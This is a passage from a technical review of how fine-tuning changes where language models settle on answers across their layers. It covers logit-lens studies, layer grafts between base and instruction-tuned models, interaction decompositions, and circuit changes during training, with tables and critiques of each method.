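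This is some of the best evidence that fine-tuning can delay part of a procedural answer, but its scope is narrow. Curth and colleagues patched at most 30 stories per setting, using only those where changing the relation changed the prediction. The models were also small and solved the puzzles poorly before training, so the comparison doesn't separate a change in location from learning to solve the puzzles.

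### Late answers in reasoning models

Some models write out long reasoning before they answer, so the final answer can become readable from the model's activations long before it appears in the text. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, applied the logit lens at each step of such reasoning and recorded the probability of the correct answer at every second layer. This probability was close to chance in early layers, rose through the middle layers and often increased sharply near the last layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, more than 80% of the increase came in the last 13% of layers in 12 of the 14 configurations.

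Li and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5's instruction-tuned models with versions of Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model, R1. The sharp late rise was more pronounced in the R1-trained model at 32 billion parameters, but the difference was much smaller at 7 billion. Both models in each pair had already been post-trained, so this isn't a before-and-after comparison. The 7-billion-parameter R1-trained model started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialized in mathematics, so the difference between the two sizes may partly reflect different starting points.

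The study measured the rise by dividing the answer's probability at the last layer by its probability at the first, which can exaggerate it. For the 32-billion-parameter R1 model, this ratio was 65,600 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and below 1 on MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions. But a final probability of 0.6 gives a ratio of 60,000 if the first layer assigns 0.00001, and only 600 if it assigns 0.001. A large ratio can therefore come mostly from a very low probability at the first layer rather than from a change in the late layers.

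To check whether the readable answer affects the output, Li and colleagues changed the last token's hidden state along the answer's direction in the unembedding matrix. If $u$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the edited state is

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha\,(u^{\top}h)\,u$$

They tried strengths $\alpha$ of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported the one that changed the answer's probability the most. The table gives the share of questions on which the edit changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. ProsQA asks a model to follow links between invented categories.

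| Model | Task | 50% of depth | 75% | 86% | 93–97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | ProsQA | 15% | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| R1-trained 32B | ProsQA | 10% | 25% | 55% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MATH-500 | 25% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| R1-trained 32B | MATH-500 | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ProsQA | 8% | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| R1-trained 7B | ProsQA | 38% | 25% | 27% | 35% |

The 32-billion-parameter R1 model's results on ProsQA are consistent with the answer appearing in late layers, but on MATH-500 the largest effect is halfway through the model. Each figure at that model size is based on 20 questions, so 55% means 11 questions.

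The edit is also harsher than removing a direction. A strength of 1 removes the answer's component, but a strength of 5 reverses and enlarges it, turning 3 into −12. In one such case, the model began normally and then repeated fragments of the answer, so a changed answer can mean that the edit disrupted the model's writing. Even without this problem, a late peak would be weak evidence about where the model worked out the answer. Near the end of a model, the unembedding direction more closely matches the direction that later layers respond to, as Zahedi and colleagues found in Gemma, so the edit may miss the same answer in earlier layers.

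Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found no sign that R1 training makes models use more of their depth. One of their measures was the layer where the convergence gap falls below half its maximum. On school mathematics problems, this was layer 57 in the 32-billion-parameter base model, 58 in the instruction-tuned version and 55 in the R1-trained one. In the 14-billion-parameter models, the layers were 40, 41 and 39.

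These results are compatible with Zhou's. If post-training doubled the gap at every layer, Zhou would find a much larger gap in the late layers, but the halfway point, the layer where the gap reaches half its maximum, wouldn't move. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that their lens measures are unstable. For the smallest R1-trained model, the halfway point was layer 1 on school mathematics and layer 24 on contest problems. Li and colleagues tracked one correct answer instead of the whole distribution, and the probability of that answer can rise late without much effect on the halfway point.

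### Three explanations for a later commitment

A post-trained model might need more computation before it can choose a word. This can happen, since LoRA delayed the arrival of some information at the last token in the family puzzles. Extra computation explains Zhou's result less convincingly. The difference nearly vanished on matched predictions in text from the base models, and adding the template greatly increased it on identical responses, although a template gives the model no new fact to look up or sum to work out. The template could still trigger extra computation to decide on tone or whether to refuse a request. For factual answers, Du and colleagues found nearly unchanged causal maps, which is evidence against a large delay.

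Alternatively, the late layers might change how the model expresses an answer it has already reached. Asked for the capital of France, a descendant might have "Paris" as its top decoded word at layer 24 but "The" at layer 30, because it answers in full sentences. Its commitment layer would be 30 even if it had retrieved the fact no later than the base model. A real example is Phi-4-Reasoning, a post-trained Microsoft model, on the ten-step family puzzles. Its accuracy under the lens reached up to 50% at intermediate layers but fell to 10% at the last layer, where the top token was often a blank to fill in. Curth and colleagues think this may be partly because they didn't use the prompt format the model was post-trained to expect.

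When Zhou swapped MLP layers between models, the late layers also had the largest effect. But a change in how a model expresses its answer can originate earlier. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) reports that late changes in instruction-following models derived from Llama-3.1-8B depend heavily on changes to earlier computation. Laubrock asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text. Post-training made the answers less accurate on average, and in the two models with checkpoints from each stage of training, the weights responsible were in the early layers.

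Finally, the lens may fit the post-trained model less well. Li and colleagues compared the logit lens with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into another prompt and has the model describe it in words. At middle layers, Patchscopes found the answer at 24.4% of reasoning steps where the logit lens missed it, and the reverse never happened. The logit lens can therefore place an answer at too late a layer.

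Zhou's tuned-lens result is some evidence against a change of coordinates as the explanation. If such a change had created the difference, correcting for it should have made the difference smaller, but it was larger with the tuned lens than with the raw one. This argument works only if the tuned lens fits both models equally well on the text they read. Belrose and colleagues trained both their LLaMA and Vicuna lenses on general text, so the similar results on chat conversations don't show that either lens fits Vicuna as well as LLaMA's lens fits LLaMA. The largest penalty on general text was 0.3 bits per byte, or about 0.8 nats per token at roughly four bytes per token, which is as large as the difference Zhou found with the tuned lens.

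Late changes in expression seem to best explain most of Zhou's result, because they would account for both the extra changes in the top word and the strong effect of the template. Testing this would require tracking the answer word, such as "Paris", as well as the first word of the reply. If only the expression changes, "Paris" should become readable at the same layer in both models, and the handoff should stay where it was. A later handoff would suggest extra computation, regardless of the lens results. One could test the fit of the lens by training a separate tuned lens for each model on the same mixture of plain text and conversations, then checking whether the difference in the convergence gap disappears.

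## Exchanging layers between a base model and its descendant

A difference that appears only in a model's late layers may depend on a change that training made in a much earlier layer. Suppose the imaginary 12-layer model used to answer "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris", but after fine-tuning it begins "The capital is". The lens shows "The" overtaking "Paris" at layer 11. Layer 11 may now raise the score of "The" whatever the prompt. It could also be that layer 4 now adds a vector marking the prompt as a question, and layer 11 raises the score only when that vector is present. If the output step doesn't score the vector's direction, the lens readings are the same in both cases.

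An experimenter can distinguish the two cases by running the base model's layers 1 to 8 followed by the descendant's layers 9 to 12. If this hybrid answers "The", the late change works on its own. If it answers "Paris", the late layers depend on something in the descendant's earlier ones. Replacing a block of layers in one model with the same block from a related model is called a layer graft, and is possible here because the two models have the same architecture and started from the same weights.

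### A circuit that the base model already had

An earlier study, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), moved activations rather than layers between models. It told Llama-7B and three of its descendants what was in seven labeled boxes, in statements such as "The apple is in Box F", then had them complete "Box F contains the".

Prakash and colleagues found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that could do this task as well as the whole model, with every other head fixed at its average output. Some of these heads work out where the box in question appears in the list and pass that position to the last token, where other heads use it to fetch the object. They then tested the same 72 heads in the descendants.

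| Model | Further training | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of heads scored 1% at most. Training on arithmetic therefore improved a non-arithmetic task, and nearly half of the improvement came through heads that already performed that task in the base model. The rest depended on additional heads. The circuits that Prakash and colleagues found in Goat and FLoat had 175 heads, included most of the original ones and worked in the same way.

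Copying the outputs of the object-fetching heads from Goat or FLoat into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Copying the outputs of the heads that transmit the position also helped considerably. "Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms: A Case Study on Entity Tracking" concludes that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism instead of building a new one, and for this task the evidence is good. But the copied outputs of Goat's fetching heads already reflected Goat's better information about position, so the experiment can't show whether those heads would do as well with the states that Llama-7B supplies.

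### Late MLPs and the convergence gap

Zhou moved weights between models to find out which layers widen the convergence gap in instruction-tuned models. In five of the six model families, Zhou exchanged the MLPs in a window of about 40% of the layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the early window was layers 0 to 12, the middle one 9 to 21 and the late one 19 to 31. Both models read identical text. The table gives the average change in the gap over the last 20% of layers, in nats.

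| MLPs exchanged | Instruction-tuned MLPs in the base model | Base MLPs in the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Early | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Middle | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| Late | +0.34 | −0.51 |

The late grafts widened the gap in all five base models, by between 0.12 (Mistral) and 0.61 (Gemma), and the reverse swaps narrowed it in all five instruction-tuned models. Any disturbance so close to the output might have widened the gap, so Zhou also applied random changes of matched size. Their effect was only +0.003, compared with +0.327 for the real graft in the same test.

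The comparison between windows favors the late window because it contains the layers where Zhou measured the gap. Early and middle MLPs can affect those layers only through the hidden states they pass on.

A follow-up check on 600 prompts weakens the result for grafts. The late graft widened the gap in the final layers by only 0.070 nats (95% interval −0.048 to +0.189). The effect was clearer, at +0.365 nats, when Zhou averaged over all the layers that had received new MLPs. The reverse swap still narrowed the gap in the final layers by 0.625 nats. Swapping an earlier window narrowed it by 0.384 nats, so the delay does not begin at a sharp boundary.

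If the late MLPs produced the delay on their own, putting them into a base model should add about as much delay as removing them from the descendant takes away. In the original experiment, it added two-thirds as much. In the follow-up check, it added about a ninth as much, which suggests that the late MLPs depend heavily on other parts of the instruction-tuned model.

Zhou also let Gemma 3 4B write freely with the base model's late MLPs in place. Gemma had shown the largest effect of the late graft and the second-largest of the late swap, so it is a favorable case. Blinded judges preferred the unmodified instruction-tuned model on 94.7% of 225 prompts that tested whether a model replied like an assistant. The average rating fell from 4.73 to 3.93 after the late swap, but was 4.75 after an early swap. Compliance with requested formats fell from 57% to 41%. The modified model answered two fewer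 of 60 knowledge questions correctly and solved three more of 40 reasoning problems. The tests are small, but they fit the view that the late layers mostly change how an answer is expressed.

### Four combinations of earlier and later layers

*Same Targets, Different Computation*, another paper by Zhou, measures how much a late change depends on earlier ones. It cuts both models at the same layer. $U_B$ and $U_D$ are the states that the base model and the descendant produce below the cut, and $L_B$ and $L_D$ are their layers above it. For each combination, Zhou compares the score of the word the descendant prefers, $t^+$, with that of the word the base model prefers, $t^-$:

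$$Y(U,L) = \mathrm{logit}_{U,L}(t^+) - \mathrm{logit}_{U,L}(t^-)$$

Replacing the base model's late layers with the descendant's has one effect after the base model's states and another after the descendant's:

$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B,L_D) - Y(U_B,L_B), \qquad \Delta_D = Y(U_D,L_D) - Y(U_D,L_B)$$

The interaction is the difference between the two effects, $C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B$. In the imaginary model, with the cut after layer 8, the score of "The" minus the score of "Paris" might be as follows.

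| | Layer 11 always raises "The" | Layer 11 needs the vector from layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| $Y(U_B,L_B)$ | −3 | −3 |
| $Y(U_B,L_D)$ | 1 | −3 |
| $Y(U_D,L_B)$ | −3 | −3 |
| $Y(U_D,L_D)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\Delta_B$ | 4 | 0 |
| $\Delta_D$ | 4 | 4 |
| $C$ | 0 | 4 |

An experiment within the descendant alone would find $\Delta_D = 4$ in both columns and couldn't tell them apart. The interaction is also part of the total difference between the two models:

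$$Y(U_D,L_D) - Y(U_B,L_B) = \Delta_B + \left[Y(U_D,L_B) - Y(U_B,L_B)\right] + C$$

The three terms are what the late change achieves alone, what the early change achieves alone, and what they achieve only together.

To choose the words, Zhou had both models continue the same prompt until their top predictions first differed. All four combinations used the descendant's final normalization and unembedding, so a difference in the output step couldn't affect the comparison. The cut was at about 60% of the depth (layer 19 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B).

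A large change in the late layers does not always depend heavily on training in the earlier layers. OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics. On mathematics prompts, its late layers moved the score toward OpenMath2's own word by 3.430 when they received the base model's states and by 3.275 when they received OpenMath2's. The difference between these shifts, the interaction, was about −0.15, and its confidence interval included zero. A shift of 3.43 multiplies the ratio of the probability of OpenMath2's word to that of the base model's word by about 31.

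General instruction tuning gave a different result. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the late layers raised the score by an average of 0.759 when they received the base model's states and 2.439 when they received the instruction-tuned model's states. Less than a third of the late layers' effect therefore remained without the earlier changes. The difference between the two effects, called the interaction, averaged 1.680 and was positive in every pair, ranging from 1.253 in Llama to 2.534 in Mistral.

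When the late layers received base states, they still changed the top word in 48.6% of cases, compared with 52.9% when they received the instruction-tuned model's states. However, they moved the instruction-tuned model's word into first place in only 22.3% of cases with base states, compared with 51.3% with the instruction-tuned model's states.

The interaction was positive at every depth where Zhou cut the models, from +1.667 with the cut at 40% of the depth to +0.340 when only the last layer was exchanged. These figures apply only where the two models disagree. At randomly chosen later disagreements, the interaction was 56% as large.

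Such disagreements can affect the final answer. On school mathematics problems, Zhou forced Meta's instruction-tuned Llama to write either its own word or the base model's at the first meaningful disagreement, then let it continue normally. The model solved 74.9% of the problems when it continued from its own word and 71.7% when it continued from the base model's. This test used the complete instruction-tuned model, so it doesn't show how well a hybrid would solve the problems.

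### The same responses, requested in familiar words or in code

OpenMath2 and the instruction-tuned models differ in their data, training method and much else. To isolate one possible cause of the different interactions, Zhou trained pairs of models on identical responses, each giving the answer to a short problem as plain text, JSON, XML or a reversed string. The models in a pair differed only in whether their training prompts named the format in an ordinary instruction or used an invented code for it, such as "::DAX::".

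Zhou used LoRA to train three models of each kind from Qwen3-4B and three of each kind from Llama-3.1-8B, using different random seeds. Each run used 1,928 examples and the same number of updates. All the models learned the task, producing the requested format at least 99.8% of the time. The table shows the interaction at the first token of the response, averaged over 468 test prompts.

| Base model | Seed | Ordinary instruction | Invented code | Difference |
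|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60 | +0.83 | +3.88 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61 | +0.37 | +9.87 | +9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62 | +1.58 | +5.71 | +4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62 | −3.82 | +2.91 | +6.73 |

Codes raised the interaction by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. The interaction rose in all six comparisons, but the size of the increase varied about threefold between seeds of the same model.

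A plausible explanation is that the base model's early layers already recognize a request for JSON but not the code "::DAX::", so new late layers can act immediately only on the JSON request. During fine-tuning, the early layers can learn to interpret the code, and the late layers then come to depend on that interpretation. The experiment shows that two models can learn to give the same responses while dividing the computation differently between early and late layers, but it doesn't show which layers interpret the code.

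The Llama results complicate this account. Five of the six Llama interactions were negative, meaning that the fine-tuned late layers usually had a larger effect after base states than after fine-tuned ones. This is possibly because the early changes alone favored the right token, which left less room for the late layers to improve the prediction. Codes reduced this tendency, but the late layers worked better after their own early layers in only one of the three runs.

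The size of the effect also depends on the comparison word. Zhou first compared each target with the alternative that the base model ranked highest under the same prompt, but this alternative was the same for both kinds of prompt in only 2 of 468 cases. Zhou then switched to one shared alternative per pair, before combining the runs. Using the target's score alone, the difference was +2.15 for Qwen, with an interval that barely excluded zero, and +4.13 for Llama. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than its size, especially for Qwen.

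### Which late changes work on their own

Changes to the later layers seem to work on their own when the base model's earlier layers already supply what they need. OpenMath2 is the clearest example, since a base model can read mathematics problems even if it solves them badly. Chat models depend more on their own early layers. On a common set of 1,400 prompts, the interaction was −0.54 for OpenMath2 but +1.57 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the Tulu series, which starts from the same base model, the interaction grew from +0.46 after supervised fine-tuning to +2.20 at the end of post-training.

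The R1-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B had an interaction of +1.39, so the models don't divide neatly into mathematical changes that work alone and conversational ones that don't. An interaction near zero doesn't always mean that a late change is independent, because late layers that had learned nothing relevant to the prompts would give the same result. This could explain the interactions of −0.002 and +0.018 on the common prompts for two models with further pretraining on code and biomedical text.

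Fine-tuning that helps models judge negated statements is a clear case where the fine-tuned late layers bring no improvement on their own. Laubrock joined the lower layers of the base models OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B to the upper layers of their fine-tuned versions. The scores below measure how well a model separates true statements from false ones. Zero is chance, and a negative score means the model tends to rank false statements above true ones.

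| Layers from the base model | OLMo 2 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 3.20 | 4.15 |
| First 8 of 32 | 3.76 | 4.15 |
| First 16 of 32 | 0.38 | −0.94 |
| All (base model) | 0.63 | −0.87 |

A hybrid of the base model's first 16 layers and the fine-tuned model's upper half performed no better than the base model. In Apertus, the reverse hybrid, with the first 12 layers from the fine-tuned model and the other 20 from the base model, scored 4.15, the same as the complete fine-tuned model. The improvement came from the middle of the network, and the base model's upper layers could already use it.

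Newly learned facts fall between these cases. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) trained four models on invented facts about which actors had starred together. They then ran the original model but switched to the fine-tuned weights at chosen tokens. This method changes only the computation and leaves earlier results in place, whereas patching a late state would have overwritten the information already accumulated there.

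Using the fine-tuned weights at the first actor's name and at the last token restored nearly all of the new knowledge, while using them everywhere else restored almost none. In some models and sentences, using them at the last token alone was enough, so a model can retrieve a new fact at the end of the prompt even when the states at the name came from a model that never learned it. Retrieval at the last token was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

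Even this late retrieval often depended on other fine-tuned weights. In Gemma and Llama 3, Nief and colleagues could limit the weights trained on the tested facts to the MLPs and attention output matrices at the last token, mostly in late layers. But the other attention weights at the first name and the last token had to come from a model trained on sentences of the same form. That model hadn't learned the tested facts in the direction the question required. Late layers can therefore supply the fact, using a retrieval process learned in earlier layers.

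Grafting layers from the middle of a reasoning model into an instruction-tuned model can improve mathematical reasoning without further training. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, copied blocks of layers from reasoning models into six instruction-tuned models. They chose the block where reasoning training had most changed how a layer's activations relate to those elsewhere in the model. In the Llama pair, this was layers 15 to 22 of 32. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 points on the mathematics problems used to choose the blocks, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two sets of harder competition problems. Grafts of the same width that didn't overlap the chosen blocks lowered accuracy on average.

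The grafts improved mathematics scores without transferring the reasoning models' factual knowledge. In five of the six groups, the reasoning model scored 7.6 to 21.8 points higher on trivia than the instruction-tuned one, but the grafts changed trivia scores by between −5.0 and +2.8 points. This is some evidence that these blocks' contribution is procedural, although a graft chosen with trivia questions might have transferred more facts.

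Layers that improve one model when copied into it may not be necessary in the model they came from. Lee and colleagues copied layers 13 to 18 from a medical model into its instruction-tuned parent, which raised the parent's accuracy on medical questions from 63.2% to 69.6%. If the medical model depended on those layers, replacing them with the parent's should have lowered its accuracy, but it went from 73.0% to 73.8%. Backup routes in the medical model could explain this.

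### Whether hybrids are a fair test

A hybrid's late layers receive states that they did not receive in training, so a hybrid can fail even if the base model has all the necessary information, because the late layers may need it in a different form. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that an intervention can easily create unnatural states. If a model's normal states fill a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside it. They found that three common methods of changing states within a single model produce such unnatural states.

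Grant and colleagues consider unnatural states harmless if their difference from natural ones doesn't affect later layers, and harmful if it activates a route that the model doesn't normally use. A hybrid carries the same risk. When it reliably produces the descendant's answer, as with OpenMath2, the late layers can evidently use the base model's states. When it doesn't, those states may lack the necessary information or hold it in a form that the late layers can't use.

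In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou tested whether a rotation between the two models' states could explain the interaction, fitting the rotation on half of the prompts and applying it to the other half. The average interaction for the five instruction-tuned pairs barely changed, from +1.609 to +1.615, so a simple rotation is an unlikely explanation. Fine-tuning could still change the form of the states in ways that no single rotation would correct.

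Hybrids can also score higher or lower than both of the models they combine. When Laubrock tested judgments of authorship on textbook summaries, the Apertus base model scored +0.43 and the fine-tuned version −0.04, on a scale like the previous one. A hybrid with its first eight layers from the fine-tuned model and the rest from the base model scored −0.50, while one with only its first layer from the fine-tuned model scored +0.73. That layer can't have carried over an ability that the fine-tuned model lacked, so the improvement must come from the combination.

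As a control, Laubrock built hybrids for judging factual statements, a task on which the base and fine-tuned models performed similarly. The hybrids' scores were no more than 0.08 outside the range between the parents' scores, which is good evidence that joining the models doesn't generally break them. However, both parents scored well above chance on this task but close to chance on the summaries, and a small disturbance can more easily reorder judgments that are nearly random.

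The effect of exchanging layers also depends on the stage of training. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three speech-recognition models on Chinese dialects. In some runs, errors rose sharply within the first few updates and then fell again. Hybrids of original and partly trained layers worked worst near that peak, and the layers at which they failed differed between models and between updates. By the tenth update, the mismatch was generally smaller. The partly trained models were themselves failing at the peak, so some of the hybrids' errors came from damaged layers rather than from combining layers from two models. Even so, a hybrid made from an early checkpoint could suggest a dependence between layers that later training removes.

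## Training experiments that test why later layers change

Exchanging layers can show which layers carry a change in a model's behavior, but not why training changed those layers. Late layers may change most because the task requires a change near the output, such as a new way of phrasing answers, or because the architecture concentrates change there. They may also change most because they receive a stronger correction signal. This signal, the gradient, is computed from the error at the output and passed backward through the layers, and it can weaken along the way. To separate these causes, researchers have to run the training themselves and vary one factor at a time.

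### Equal updates in every layer

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, ran 240 fine-tuning experiments on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Thirteen were transformers, and the other two used different architectures. Billa recorded the hidden states for a fixed set of 290 inputs at seven depths, before and after training. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the states from one depth before and after training, centered and scaled to the same overall size, the change at that depth is

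$$\Delta = \min_R \lVert X - YR \rVert$$

where $R$ can be any rotation or reflection. A mere rotation of the states therefore counts as no change, and the largest possible value is about 1.41. Billa then fitted a straight line through the seven values. A positive slope means that the change tends to grow toward the output.

The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs with ordinary training. The overall tendency is clear, but this count slightly overstates it because one of the five training settings froze the lower half of the layers, which makes a positive slope much more likely. A positive slope also doesn't always mean that the last layer changed most. In one run with Pythia-160M, the change was 1.18 at 40% of the depth but 0.57 at the last layer.

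To test whether larger updates in late layers cause this tendency, Billa rescaled every layer's update after each training step:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{old}} + 0.001\,\frac{\lVert W_{\text{old}}\rVert}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert}\,\Delta W$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the update that the optimizer proposes. Suppose two layers both have weights of size 100, and the optimizer proposes an update of size 0.02 for the early one and 0.5 for the late one. After rescaling, both updates have size 0.1 but keep their original directions. If unequal update sizes were the only cause of the slope, rescaling should remove it.

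The table shows the slopes for two training objectives, word prediction (as in pretraining) and SimCSE. SimCSE trains a model to produce similar vectors when it encodes the same sentence twice and dissimilar vectors for different sentences. In a sequential block, the MLP receives the state after attention has updated it, while in a parallel block it receives the same state as attention.

| Model | Block | Word prediction, ordinary | Word prediction, equal updates | SimCSE, ordinary | SimCSE, equal updates |
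|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.265 | 0.238 | 0.546 | 0.668 |
| OPT-125M | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| Pythia-160M | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.418 | −0.106 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 | 0.397 | −0.146 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 | 0.216 | Not tested |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 | 0.323 | Not tested |

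For word prediction, the slope in the small models appears to remain in sequential blocks and to weaken or vanish in parallel ones. The pattern is the opposite in the two larger models, so the type of block can't be the whole explanation. The negative SimCSE slopes are hard to interpret. Billa suggests that the early layers of these models receive almost no gradient from such objectives, so the rescaling mostly magnifies noise there.

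The slopes that remain under equal updates make the concentration of change in later layers look more robust than it is. In BERT-base, ordinary training on word prediction changed the last layer's states five times as much as those at 10% of the depth (0.330 against 0.066). With equal updates, the ratio fell to less than two (0.512 against 0.292), although the slope hardly changed. In OPT-125M, the ratio fell from about 40 to about 4. Unequal updates therefore seem to account for much of the concentration, even in models where the slope remains. In Pythia-160M, the change peaked at 40% of the depth, so the layers changed unequally even though the slope was zero.

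Changes from every layer also accumulate in the residual stream, so some of the remaining slope could appear even if training changed all layers equally.

The training objective matters too. Before training, Billa measured how much each objective's gradient at the last layer differed from that of the pretraining objective. In eight of nine models, objectives with larger differences tended to produce steeper slopes, though each model had only four or five objectives to compare.

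These results don't show that the model retrieves answers from a different location. Billa measured how much the states changed but didn't test which states determine an answer, and a state can change considerably in directions that don't affect the answer.

### The layers that change most and the layers worth training

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also found the largest changes near the output. When they fine-tuned OLMo 2 13B, the attention weights in the last layer changed about twice as much as those in the early layers. They suggest this happens because the gradient weakens as it travels backward, but they didn't test this. Billa's experiment partly supports their explanation.

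The layers that changed most were not the best ones to train. Zhao and colleagues divided the models into five blocks of layers and concentrated roughly the same number of LoRA parameters in different blocks. On school mathematics problems, OLMo 2 7B scored 37.5% when they trained only the second block from the input and 28% when they spread the parameters over all layers. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 13.5% when they trained only the last block and 19% when they trained all layers.

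This agrees with Ramnauth and Scassellati's finding that new procedures generalize best when the middle layers learn them, though higher layers worked better for mathematics in the one-layer experiments in *L2-LoRA*. In Billa's test of where to place LoRA, choosing the layers whose states had changed most usually beat a random choice in Mamba, which isn't a transformer, but not in BERT-base. Training all layers usually worked better than either. The size of the change in a layer's states is therefore a poor guide to how much that layer contributes to learning a task.

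### How circuits change during fine-tuning

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, looked at which parts of a model affect its answers. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B and extracted circuits repeatedly along the way. A circuit here is a small network of weight matrices and the connections between them that largely reproduces the model's behavior on a task. For a connection from matrix $i$ to matrix $j$, the effect $I_{ij}$ is how much the output changes when activation patching replaces what $i$ sends to $j$. Circuit distance adds up the changes in these effects between two versions of the model, $\theta$ and $\theta'$:

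$$\mathrm{CD} = \sum_{i,j}\left|I_{ij}^{\theta}-I_{ij}^{\theta'}\right|$$

Suppose three connections have effects of 0.5, 0.3 and 0 before training and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 afterward. The distance is 0.3 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.7, and the model now relies on a connection it didn't use before. But if training had doubled every effect, to 1.0, 0.6 and 0, the distance would be 0.8 even though the same connections mattered in the same proportions. Chen and colleagues rescale the distances so that tasks are comparable, but a single scale factor per task can't distinguish these two cases.

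Circuit stability asks whether the circuit depends on the choice of examples. Chen and colleagues extracted it from two random samples, each with a fifth of the task's data, and compared the order in which the two circuits rank the connections:

$$\mathrm{CS} = \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\left[\rho(C_s,C_{s'})\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical. Low stability suggests that the model does not yet do the task in one consistent way.

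They compared two tasks they classify as skills, completing a repeated name and reversing a list, with two they classify as knowledge, FEVER and zsRE, which require facts. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B, with distances in units of 0.00001.

| Task | Attention distance | MLP distance | Attention stability | MLP stability | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated name | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 23.6 |
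| Reversed list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 33.6 |
| FEVER | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 15.5 |
| zsRE | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 18.5 |

Attention changed more than the MLPs in all four tasks. In another test, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, the MLPs changed more, with a distance of 0.95 compared with 0.89 for attention. The size of the usual difference is hard to judge because the distance is a sum, and attention has many more connections that can contribute to it. Each layer has dozens of attention matrices, split among its heads, but only two MLP matrices in this analysis. The stability scores don't have this problem, and they also show that the MLP part of the circuit was more stable.

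The model was the same, so the number of connections can't explain why skills changed more than knowledge. However, the model also improved more on the skills, so the difference may reflect how much it learned rather than the kind of task. In other tests, circuits changed more for tasks where the model started below 40% accuracy than for those where it started above 70%. Comparing skills and facts with equal starting accuracy and equal gains would separate the two explanations.

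However, a circuit can change without learning. Chen and colleagues trained the model on a total of 500 questions from three tasks, all of which it already answered correctly. The attention distances were still between 0.80 and 1.07, compared with 1.35 to 1.89 for the tasks with low starting accuracy. Some of this change may be measurement noise, because even two samples from the same task can give somewhat different circuits.

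These results support the idea that fine-tuning changes procedures more easily than facts, but they aren't evidence that procedures move to later layers, because circuit distance doesn't measure depth. The distance can rise as much when a task shifts to another head in the same layer as when it shifts to a head ten layers later.

### Choosing what to train from an old map

If circuits change during training, a circuit identified beforehand may be a poor guide to which components to train. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing three versions of fine-tuning. One trained all the components, one trained only the 800 identified as important in the initial circuit (about a fifth of the total), and one trained 800 random components. In all three, the model had to learn the target task while keeping its ability to answer general science questions.

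On arithmetic, training only the mapped components worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training random components. Chen and colleagues varied the number of components from 500 to 4,000, and final accuracy ranged from 71% to 76% with mapped components and from 72% to 75% with random ones. The benefit apparently came from training fewer parameters, rather than from which ones were trained.

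The random selection kept the map's ratio of attention to MLP components, so it still used some of the map's information. The comparison therefore shows that the choice of specific components made little difference, but not whether the ratio mattered.

Chen and colleagues argue that maps appear to work in other studies because those studies mostly deal with knowledge in MLPs, where circuits change less. To test this, they trained Mistral-7B to forget either biological knowledge or the skill of completing repeated names. When they used the map to choose which components to train, the model's error rate on the biological questions was 73.6%, compared with 71.6% for random components, and the model kept slightly more of its general ability. For the skill, the error rates were 95.5% with the map and 95.2% with random components. The results fit the prediction, but a two-point advantage on one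 knowledge task is modest support for a claim about knowledge in general.

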